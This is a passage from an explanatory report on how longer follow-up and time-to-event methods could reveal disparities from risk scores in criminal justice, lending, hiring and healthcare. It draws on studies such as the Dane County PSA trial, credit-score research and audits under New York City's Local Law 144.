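People with the same score may also have different outcomes because officials treat them differently. Suppose everyone with a certain score has a 30% chance of being arrested again without help and a 15% chance with it. If 60% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants get help, their arrest rates are 21% and 25.5%. The score predicts the risk of arrest without help equally well for both groups, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in how many people got help. Han and colleagues' test cannot detect this because it uses the score category as a proxy for the officials' decision.

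*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging a score by the risk a person would face under one specified decision, usually the decision not to intervene. The paper rejects counterfactuals of race or sex for this purpose because they can lead to withholding help from those who need it. If a girl is failing at school because of discrimination, treating her as though she had been a boy all along would suggest that she needs no tutor.

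The difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention to people who received it. Coston and colleagues estimate it with two models. One predicts the chance that a case receives the intervention, written π, and the other predicts the outcome without it, written s. Let T be 1 if the case received the intervention and 0 if not, and let Y be the observed outcome. The estimated average risk without intervention is the average over all cases of

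s + [(1 − T) / (1 − π)] × (Y − s)

A case that received the intervention contributes only its predicted risk. Each of the other cases contributes its predicted risk plus the error in that prediction. The error gets more weight if the case was likely to receive the intervention, because it represents similar cases that did. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate can be accurate even if one of the two models, for risk or for the chance of intervention, is wrong.

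Coston and colleagues applied this to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The decision was whether to investigate a family, and the outcome was another referral within six months. They trained one model on all the observed outcomes, as is standard, and another to predict the risk of another referral if the family was not investigated.

An ordinary comparison with observed outcomes made the second model look poorly calibrated by race. Staff had investigated Black families more often, and investigation reduced the chance of another referral, so the observed outcomes understated those families' original risk. In the doubly robust evaluation, the second model was well calibrated for both groups, while the standard model underestimated risk for both.

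If staff investigated half of all calls, as they did at the time, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of the very high-risk cases in which officials eventually removed a child from home, while the other model would have selected 73% of them for investigation.

The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome. Coston and colleagues had over 1,000 variables for each call and consider this assumption reasonable, but no test can confirm it. The assumption would be much less reasonable for the Broward data, because the files contain little of what a judge learns about a defendant in court.

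### A randomised trial of showing judges a score

Random assignment avoids that assumption. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first real-world trial of giving judges a risk score. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Local rules turn the ratings into a recommendation. The court can release a person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Clerks numbered the cases in order of arrival, so whether the judge received the PSA was effectively random.

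The preliminary analysis covered 1,891 people, each followed for a year. Judges granted signature bonds in 74.4% of cases with the PSA and 74.8% without it. New crimes followed in 27% of cases with the PSA and 28% without it. Imai and colleagues found no significant effect of the PSA on racial differences in bail decisions among men. They found tentative evidence that it widened a gender gap, making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated risky.

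Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same preliminary data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to test whether seeing the recommendation made judges' decisions more accurate. They counted cash bail as an error if the person would have stayed out of trouble with a signature bond. Judges made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, but their error rate did not change. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than judges imposed it. Following it automatically would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants.

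*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Seeing the PSA had a modest effect on courts' decisions. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court saw the PSA and 58% when it did not. But new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

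Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If bail had so little effect, a better score would have made little difference.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of studies from several disciplines, similarly concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This makes it less likely that officials' use of COMPAS produced the Broward gap, though one county's experience with a different score can't rule it out.

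The trial's main comparison counted new crimes only while a person's case was pending, so it would miss any harmful effect of the bail decision that appeared after the case ended.

A trial of this design could show whether a score contributes to the racial gap among people with the same score. Because staff calculate the score in every case, researchers could compare the gap when judges saw the score with the gap when they did not. If the gap was the same size in both halves of the trial, showing judges the score had not created it. Researchers would need about 2,500 arrests within a single score category to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hazard ratio of 1.25 in one half from no gap in the other, even with equal numbers of Black and white defendants. The preliminary Dane County data contained 523 people with a new crime across all scores.

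## What would longer follow-up reveal about lending systems?

Lending closely matches the recidivism setting. A credit score rates each applicant, a lender makes a decision on a known date, and credit bureaus record whether the borrower later falls 90 days behind on a payment. Researchers have found racial gaps in delinquency among people with the same credit score, both 18 months and four years after the score. Each main study reports the gap for a single window, so none shows a gap that is absent early and present late.

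### Performance windows and dated defaults

Credit scorers call the follow-up period a performance window. According to Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, conventional US scores rank people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within eight quarters.

Credit researchers noticed the limits of such fixed cut-offs long before fairness auditors did. In 1999 John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas proposed survival models that estimate when a borrower will default or pay off a loan early. The researchers wanted to improve credit scoring, not to compare racial groups.

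Defining default as being 90 days behind on payments also delays when an audit can detect it. If the first payment on a new loan is due after one month, even a borrower who never pays can't default until about month four, so an audit at three months would find no defaults in any group. An auditor could shorten the wait by counting payments that are 30 days late instead, but that would include many people who soon catch up.

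Credit records also often don't show exactly when an account went bad, as the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) warns. Some student loans and medical or utility bills first appear as new accounts when they are already in trouble. In the report's data, excluding these types of account removed only about 10% of the new accounts but more than half of the bad ones.

In a time-to-event study, this error would move old defaults into the first months of follow-up and could create a false early gap between groups. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) found in *Credit Access in the United States* that 24% of Black and 10% of white 25-year-olds had a medical bill in collection.

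### Four years of repayment at the same score

Bakker and colleagues linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Their main comparison covers people born between 1978 and 1985. They took each person's 2016 VantageScore, which runs from 300 to 850, and checked whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account by 2020, when the group was 35 to 42. The table shows the results for people with a score of 650.

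| Group | Delinquent within four years |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

Parents' income mattered too. At the same score, 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families became delinquent, compared with 43% from the richest fifth.

The score therefore fails calibration by group, understating Black borrowers' delinquency relative to white borrowers'. It also fails when people with the same outcome are compared. Among people with no delinquency over the four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than white people's. Even among people with no late payment on record between 1997 and 2020, Black people's scores in 2012 were about 13 points lower. As with COMPAS, an imperfect score cannot pass both tests because the groups' base rates differ.

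Income explains little of the racial gap in delinquency among people with the same credit score. Bakker and colleagues first examined delinquency between 2004 and 2008, when the same people were in their late teens and twenties. At the same score and parental income, Black people were 13.4 percentage points more likely than white people to become delinquent. Controlling for people's own household income in every year from 2003 to 2021 reduced the gap by about 20%, to 10.7 points. For delinquency between 2016 and 2020, the gap was 7.4 points with or without controlling for these income histories.

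Adding retirement savings and home equity made almost no difference in either period. Unstable work didn't seem to be the main cause either, since a large gap remained among people who had kept the same employer and a steady income.

In a small survey of 702 people aged 22 to 30, Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely than white respondents to have missed a payment in the past year. The difference fell to about 5 points when the analysis controlled for use of payday loans, pawnshop loans and similar credit. But people may turn to such lenders because they are already in financial trouble, and the survey did not compare people with the same credit score.

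Bakker and colleagues used a four-year window because they had credit records only at four-year intervals, but the score predicts delinquency over two years. To check whether this mismatch mattered, they built their own predictor of four-year delinquency and found the same pattern. They also report similar patterns with other follow-up periods, but give no figures. This suggests that the gap does not depend on waiting four years, though it doesn't show how large the gap was after one or two years.

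### Results after 18 and 24 months

The Federal Reserve study compared credit scores from June 2003 with repayment through December 2004. One measure counted people who fell 90 days behind on any account, or who had a new collection account or a public record such as a court judgment. Another measure counted serious delinquency only on accounts opened in the second half of 2003, so it is closer to an audit of lending decisions. The table gives the results for Black borrowers under TransRisk, a commercial score.

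| Measure | Rate predicted from the score | Actual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | 60.3% | 65.9% | 5.6 points |
| New accounts | 18.3% | 21.7% | 3.4 points |

The prediction is the average rate for everyone with the same score, including Black borrowers, so comparing Black borrowers only with other borrowers would show a somewhat larger difference. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood reduced the any-account difference only from 5.6 to 4.7 points. Interest rates and loan types explained almost none of the racial difference in performance on new loans, which makes it less likely that worse terms caused that difference.

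We can't subtract these 18-month figures from the four-year ones to measure growth, because the two studies used different scores, outcomes, comparison groups and years. The earlier study does show that a racial gap was already present by month 18.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, followed mortgage applicants for 24 months. They used delinquency on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit as a substitute for mortgage default among rejected applicants. The credit score was less accurate for minority applicants, explaining 18% less of the variation in default risk than it did for other applicants. In a separate model of mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as that for other applicants.

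Random error can make a score miscalibrated even if it is neither too high nor too low on average. Suppose that true creditworthiness, measured on the score's own scale, averages 700 in group A and 620 in group B, with a standard deviation of 80 in both. The score adds random error with a standard deviation of 30 in group A and 66 in group B. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of a person's true level is

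group average + r × (score − group average), where r = 80² / (80² + error²)

The value of r is 0.88 in group A and 0.60 in group B. A noisier score gives less information about the individual, so the estimate stays closer to the group average.

| Observed score | Expected true level, group A | Expected true level, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 568 | 578 |
| 650 | 656 | 638 |
| 750 | 744 | 697 |

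At a score of 650, people in group B are riskier than people in group A. The difference is larger at 750 and reverses at 550. Bakker and colleagues likewise found a larger racial gap in delinquency at high scores than at low ones, although they do not describe a reversal. Noise may therefore explain part of the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether better models could reduce the noise. Blattner and Nelson found that training separate models for minority applicants barely improved accuracy. They attribute about half of the difference in accuracy between groups to the credit files, because minority applicants more often have short or sparse histories or past defaults. Albanesi and Vamossy found that their machine-learning model was more accurate than a conventional score, with the largest gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers.

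A gap in a credit score also may not carry over to a lender's decisions. Mortgage lenders see income, savings and other information that credit bureaus lack. Bakker and colleagues report that Blattner and Nelson found no miscalibration among marginal mortgages (loans that lenders only just approved). They suggest that the extra information corrects for the score's errors. But they cite two studies in which Black mortgage borrowers had higher delinquency rates than white borrowers with similar scores. An auditor of a particular lender would therefore need data on that lender's approvals and loan outcomes.

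### Whether the lending gap starts late

As in the recidivism example, longer follow-up would almost certainly reveal a larger gap in percentage points even if the disparity were constant. A constant hazard ratio of about 1.48 would produce the four-year rates of 61% and 47% at a score of 650. If each group's rate of new delinquencies were also constant, the gap would change as follows.

| Time since the score | White borrowers delinquent | Black borrowers delinquent | Gap in percentage points |
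|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.6% | 11.1% | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 14.7% | 21.0% | 6.3 |
| 2 years | 27.2% | 37.6% | 10.4 |
| 4 years | 47.0% | 61.0% | 14.0 |

Only the last row comes from real data. The others are a benchmark for future studies. An observed gap of two or three points after two years would suggest a late start, while a gap of ten points would not.

Sample size is less of an obstacle here than in Broward County. With groups of equal size and the threshold from the recidivism test, an auditor would need about 350 delinquencies to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.48. At the rates in the table, that many would accumulate in about a year with 1,000 borrowers in each group and in about a month with 10,000. A large lender or credit bureau could therefore estimate the hazard ratio separately for each quarter, which would show whether the disparity starts late. Auditors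 in lending would not usually have to wait nine months for a significant result, though they would still have to wait for borrowers to fall 90 days behind.

The likely causes also suggest that a gap would appear early. If noisy scores are responsible, the people in each group already differ when they are scored. Bakker and colleagues trace much of the geographic variation in repayment to where people grew up. They compared children who moved between the same kinds of counties at different ages, and found that each additional childhood year in a high-repayment county made later delinquency less likely. These influences precede any adult loan, whereas the disadvantages suggested in the recidivism research accumulate after release from jail. A job loss or illness during a loan could still affect groups differently, though.

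Noise in the scores could even make a gap appear to shrink, through the same selection effect that can distort hazard ratios for rearrest. If one group's scores are noisier, borrowers with the same score vary more in risk, so that group's default rate falls faster as the riskiest borrowers drop out.

Bakker and colleagues found that the gap at a given score was largest for people in their early twenties, shrank as their credit histories grew, and was roughly stable after age 30. This finding describes how well the score works at different ages. An auditor who followed a group of 22-year-olds for eight years without updating their scores would instead be measuring how the gap changes over time after one decision.

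The economy can also produce a gap that looks delayed. People scored in June 2004 were in their fourth year of follow-up when the recession of 2007 to 2009 began. If the recession hit Black borrowers harder, the gap would widen late in follow-up for people scored in 2004 but early for people scored in 2007. Albanesi and Vamossy found that a conventional score became much less accurate during the crisis. An auditor would have to compare borrowers scored in several different years to separate the effect of time since the decision from the effect of the economy.

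### Default and early repayment as competing events

Han and colleagues suggest that their recidivism framework could test for racial bias in loans. The approved loan amount would replace the risk score category, and the event of interest would be repayment, whose timing is "often masked by time to default". In their recidivism analysis, the masking event is a return to custody.

The loan amount is an awkward substitute for a risk score because it depends on what the applicant asked for as well as on the lender's assessment of their risk. Two people with the same loan amount may therefore have received very different assessments. The loan contract also partly fixes the time to repayment. A borrower who makes every payment on a five-year loan finishes in month 60, and only early repayment or difficulty paying changes that date.

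The larger difficulty is that default and full repayment on the original terms are competing events, so once one happens to a loan, the other can't. Treating default as independent censoring assumes that defaulters would otherwise have repaid at the same rate as borrowers who kept paying. This is implausible because a lack of money both delays repayment and causes default.

Suppose that each year 20% of the borrowers with open loans in each group repay in full, while another 5% default in group A and another 20% default in group B. After three years the groups look like this.

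| Outcome after three years | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually repaid | 46% | 39% |
| Actually defaulted | 12% | 39% |
| Still paying | 42% | 22% |
| Repaid, according to a survival curve that censors defaults | 49% | 49% |

The survival curves for repayment coincide because the yearly repayment rate among open loans is the same in both groups. A log-rank test of repayment would therefore find no disparity, even though members of group B are more than three times as likely to have defaulted.

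Making default the event of interest avoids this failure, but early repayment then becomes the competing event. Borrowers often repay early by refinancing, replacing a loan with a cheaper one. Those who can refinance are probably safer than average. If the analyst treats them as censored and estimates their risk from the remaining borrowers, the survival curve overstates the risk of default.

This mistake can create a false late gap. Suppose two groups each have 100 borrowers, and 50 in each group are safe borrowers who never default. Among the rest, 20% of those who still have loans default each year, so each group has ten defaults in the first year. At the end of that year, 40 of the safe borrowers in group A refinance and leave, while nobody in group B does. Each group then has eight defaults in the second year, but the default rate is 16% among the 50 borrowers remaining in group A and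 about 9% among the 90 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate in year 2 among open loans | 16% | 9% |
| Two-year default risk, with refinancing as censoring | 24% | 18% |
| Two-year cumulative incidence of default | 18% | 18% |

The same number of people defaulted in each group in both years. An auditor who relied on the survival curve would still report a disparity in year two that was absent in year one, entirely because of differences in who refinanced.

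Cumulative incidence correctly measures the share of people who defaulted, but it can hide other differences. A group might have few defaults because its members are financially secure, or because they refinance into loans that the auditor doesn't follow. An auditor therefore needs to report default, early repayment and continued payment side by side. Han and colleagues did the equivalent for recidivism by estimating separate curves for rearrest and return to custody.

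The problem is smaller in studies that follow people instead of individual loans. Bakker and colleagues counted delinquency on any account, so a person who paid off a car loan could still be counted as delinquent on a credit card. But this outcome is not tied to a particular lender's decision.

### Fair-lending tests and the law

US fair-lending reviews focus on the day of the decision. Reviewers check whether a lender was more likely to refuse applicants from one group, or charged them more, after accounting for legitimate differences such as credit history. The Federal Reserve study included a similar test, which used a credit inquiry with no new loan as a sign of refusal. Such inquiries were more common among Black and Hispanic people than among white people with similar scores.

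The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification. Default records matter mainly for that justification, because lenders use them to show that their scores predict repayment. A gap in defaults between groups of approved borrowers with the same score does not by itself establish either kind of discrimination.

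Blattner and Nelson note that a lender could not lawfully remove such a gap by adding race to its model, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans disparate treatment. Adding race also would not help Black applicants get credit. Bakker and colleagues estimate that including race's predictive information in a credit score would widen the average Black–white score gap from 100 points to about 130.

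Federal agencies have recently withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In June 2026 the bureau withdrew earlier guidance on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups to avoid confusion with the coming revision (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

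On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB over its revision of Regulation B. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, says the bureau eliminated or narrowed three longstanding protections. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second against the change. Lenders can still study disparities over time, but they have less reason to do so if federal agencies will not act on the results.

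Missing data on race is another obstacle. Regulation B has long barred lenders from asking about race for most loans, though they must ask for it on home mortgages for monitoring. Auditors of credit cards or car loans therefore usually must estimate race. Blattner and Nelson estimated it from names and addresses, using a method they describe as similar to one the CFPB has used.

Such estimates can hide much of a gap. When the Federal Reserve replaced individuals' recorded race with the racial make-up of their census block, the average difference between Black and white people's scores fell from 28.4 to 15.1 points on a 100-point scale. If a similar error in a study of defaults halved the logarithm of the hazard ratio, the auditor would need four times as many defaults, or about 1,400 instead of about 350 in the earlier example. A disparity that existed from the start would then take much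 longer to become statistically significant.

Lenders may also discard the necessary records too soon. Regulation B has generally required them to keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision. That is just long enough for a two-year audit, but too short for one that follows borrowers for four years. Delinquencies stay on credit reports for seven years, so the outcomes can still be available after the lender has discarded the applications. For a longer audit, the lender would have to keep each applicant's original score, the decision and the loan terms beyond the required period, and then link them to later credit records.

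## What would longer follow-up reveal about hiring systems?

A loan default takes months to appear in the records, but the main harm from a hiring system happens on the day of the decision, when an employer rejects an applicant or a search tool leaves a candidate's profile out of the results the employer sees. An auditor can find a disparity of this kind immediately by comparing selection rates, so waiting would only delay a remedy.

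Other harms to job seekers and employees build up over time. The table lists outcomes an auditor might follow and the competing events that could prevent each one.

| Outcome | When an auditor can measure it | Competing events |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, or absence from search results | Day of the decision | None |
| First offer after repeated applications | Weeks to months | The person stops applying |
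| Dismissal | Months to years after hiring | Resignation, retirement |
| Resignation | Months to years after hiring | Dismissal, retirement |
| Promotion | Often years after hiring | Leaving the employer |

### New York City's annual audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and requires them to publish a summary of the results.

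The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although candidates can still sue under other laws.

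Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The city's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects seven, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can understate a disparity if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The ratio of the lower-scoring group's share to the other group's is 0.82 at the median, but it falls to 0.60 if the employer interviews the top 5%.

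The audit does not cover age or disability, or compare applicants with similar qualifications. It ends at selection, so it contains nothing about later job offers, pay, promotion or dismissal.

Many tools fall outside the law's scope. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a score and an interview equally does not need an audit.

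Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which examined 391 employers and found that 5% had posted audit reports. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer's tool meets the narrow definition.

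The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies and flagged one issue, while the state's auditors found at least 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The department received only two complaints in two years. Applicants are often unaware that these tools are used, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), so they are unlikely to complain.

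The department has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Don't Try This in New York City*, published in November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner with more staff and a research division. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still not track what happens after selection.

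### Five years of shortlists in Barcelona

The Barcelona audit shows how much an auditor can learn about selection without following candidates afterward. Galdón-Clavell studied Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. An agency analyst searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

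The totals for men and women were nearly equal. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies a hiring rate about 93% of men's. A breakdown of the shortlisting stage showed a different pattern.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.786 |
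| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.032 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in better-paid and full-time jobs. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the data, perhaps because the agency failed to reach them or someone removed their records.

These figures don't show that TalentClue caused the disparities. The agency could not see how the platform ranked candidates and kept no record of the analysts' search terms. The data lack qualifications and experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. The significance tests may also overstate certainty, since one person can appear in many entries.

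The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would still have been about three points. The rest of the narrowing occurred because the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies had changed.

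This trend, like fairness drift, is a change over calendar time. Each year's rate describes only that year's decisions, so the trend doesn't show what happened to the 2017 candidates as they waited longer for a job. An auditor could get the same trend from six single-horizon audits, one for each year.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under New York's law would have cleared the system because the hiring totals were nearly equal. But New York's rules count the people who move forward after screening, which in Barcelona means the shortlist. The shortlisting ratio in 2017 was about 0.7, so an audit of that stage would have shown a clear disparity. It would still have missed the patterns by salary, working hours and age, because the law does not require those breakdowns.

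The agency does not systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting. Its records include a "hired" status, but the near-equal hiring totals depend on what employers happened to report. The data are too incomplete for a time-to-event test of job offers, promotion or tenure. The EU's AI Act will require providers of hiring systems to monitor them after deployment, but agencies and employers hold much of the information needed to do so.

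### Repeated applications

A small disparity in each decision can add up for someone who applies for many jobs. The next table shows this using the Barcelona shortlisting rates for mid-salary jobs, 7.43% for women and 9.45% for men, under the assumption that the outcome of each application is independent of the others.

| Vacancies considered for | Women shortlisted at least once | Men shortlisted at least once | Gap in percentage points |
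|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 32.0% | 39.1% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 53.8% | 62.9% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 90.1% | 94.9% | 4.8 |

Half of the men have been shortlisted by the seventh vacancy, and half of the women by the ninth. Follow-up expresses the disparity as a number of vacancies, a measure that matters to job seekers, but the disparity was already present in the first decision, as it is in a recidivism example with a constant hazard ratio.

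Longer follow-up reveals something new when an applicant's results are not independent from one application to the next. Suppose employers select 10% of applicants from each of two groups, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for every vacancy. In group A, each application has an independent 10% chance of success. In group B, employers choose the same 10% of people every time. After ten applications, 65% of group A have had at least one success, compared with 10% of group B.

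This could happen if many employers use the same screening tool and it consistently gives low scores to certain people in group B. The annual New York audit would not detect the problem, even with records from several employers, because it does not track how often each person succeeds. An auditor would need to link each person's applications across employers. It would also be hard to tell why people stop applying, since some have found work elsewhere and others have given up.

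### Hazard models in discrimination cases

Statisticians have applied time-to-event methods to employment disputes for decades, although the examples below concern human decisions, not algorithms. In 1994 Michael Finkelstein and Bruce Levin proposed a model for age discrimination cases, in which the rate of dismissal at time t is

baseline(t) × e^(b × years over 40)

The number of years over 40 is zero for anyone aged 40 or younger. If b is zero, age makes no difference to the dismissal rate. If b is 0.05, a 50-year-old's rate is about 1.65 times that of an employee aged 40 or younger.

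To estimate b, the analyst looks at everyone still employed on the date of each dismissal. Suppose that three employees aged 35, 50 and 60 are at work and the company dismisses the oldest. The model gives this outcome a probability of 33% if b is zero and 53% if b is 0.05. The analyst chooses the value of b that makes the whole series of dismissals most probable. A wave of layoffs that raises everyone's risk equally does not affect the estimate, because the baseline cancels out. Employees leave the comparison when they resign, retire or die.

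Woodworth and Kadane (2010), in *Age- and time-varying proportional hazards models for employment discrimination*, extended this approach to let the effect of age change over time. They applied it to a company that dismissed 103 people over about 1,600 days while cutting its workforce by two-thirds. A new chief executive took over on day 862, and an employee in his fifties alleged that the new boss was targeting older staff. The employee's expert found quarterly dismissal rates of about 3% for ages 20 to 49 and 6.5% for ages 50 to 59. The case settled before trial.

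Woodworth and Kadane estimated a 79% probability that, when this employee lost his job, people his age faced a higher dismissal rate than people under 40. (Their summary table gives 65%, which seems to be another plaintiff's figure.) The evidence was strongest around day 1,275, more than a year after the chief executive arrived, and for employees aged 54 or 55.

An auditor asking whether a disparity begins late would want this kind of result, but the timing depended on an assumption about how quickly the effect of age could change. When Woodworth and Kadane assumed slower change, the probability rose to 83%, but the model no longer seemed to distinguish the periods before and after the chief executive's arrival. A reviewer called the method "staggeringly complex" and doubted that a judge or jury could follow it.

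Promotion cases need a model that accounts for people who leave before they can be promoted. Pan and Gastwirth (2013), in *Estimating restricted mean job tenures in semi-competing risk data*, reanalysed *Alexander v. Milwaukee*, in which 17 white male police lieutenants sued over promotions to captain. The police chief promoted 21 of 112 white male lieutenants and 20 of 34 female or non-white lieutenants during his seven years in office.

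Among the lieutenants who were promoted, white men had waited 7.4 years on average and the others 3.0 years. These averages leave out everyone who was still waiting. Pan and Gastwirth's hazard model includes those lieutenants until they retire or the data end. In that model, white men were promoted at 0.12 times the rate of other lieutenants with similar seniority and duties.

The jury had already found the city liable, and an appeals court upheld that finding but ordered a new calculation of damages. Pan and Gastwirth used the model to estimate how long each plaintiff would have served as captain without discrimination. For each date, they multiplied two probabilities, that the officer would have been promoted and that he would not yet have retired, then added up the results. This gave one plaintiff 65 months as captain, compared with 26 in the jury's calculation, and another 20 months instead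 of 33.

By Schoenfeld's formula, about ten promotions would give an 80% chance of detecting a disparity this extreme at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a promotion-rate ratio of 0.80 would take about 630, even if the two groups were the same size. Most employers could therefore detect only very large disparities from their own promotion records, and an auditor of a widely used hiring tool would have to combine data from many employers.

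Career patterns can also resemble discrimination. Tinkham points out in the *Hofstra Labor & Employment Law Journal* that employees usually get promotions and large raises early and keep the benefits for life. A 55-year-old who has waited a long time for a promotion may simply have reached the top of their career.

### Performance and tenure at the same score

An employer may check a hiring tool by asking whether employees with the same score perform equally well or stay equally long. In the Broward study, the corresponding outcome was a new arrest. But the employer who used the score also assigns the work, rates the employee, and decides on promotion and dismissal. A gap in these outcomes may therefore come from the score, from how managers treat people, or from both.

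Suppose that 70% of employees with a certain score do good work in both group A and group B, but managers give a poor rating to one in five good workers in group B. The records then show good performance for 70% of group A and 56% of group B. An auditor who trusts the ratings will conclude that the tool overrates group B. If the developer adjusts the tool to match the ratings, future applicants from group B will get lower scores because managers underrated earlier employees.

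Biased ratings can also hide a fault in the tool. Suppose the tool underrates group B, so that among people with the same score, 80% of group B and 70% of group A do good work. If managers wrongly record one in eight of group B's good workers as performing poorly, the recorded share of good workers is 70% in both groups. The score then looks calibrated across the groups, even though group B's applicants had to be better than group A's to get it.

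Tenure has the same weakness. Pan and Gastwirth note that officers who are unfairly denied promotion may have less reason to stay once they can retire. They found no significant difference in retirement between white men and other officers in Milwaukee, but only three of the other officers retired, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

An auditor can reduce the problem by using outcomes that managers don't judge, such as sales or error counts, although managers may still control who gets the best customers or shifts. Comparing employees under the same manager helps show whether a gap is confined to certain teams. The auditor should also analyse dismissals and resignations separately, but some people resign because of how their managers treat them.

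## What would longer follow-up reveal about healthcare systems?

Healthcare auditors can follow people for years and still track the wrong outcome, as can employers who check a hiring tool against managers' ratings. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

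The disparity arose because the score predicted healthcare costs, not illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them.

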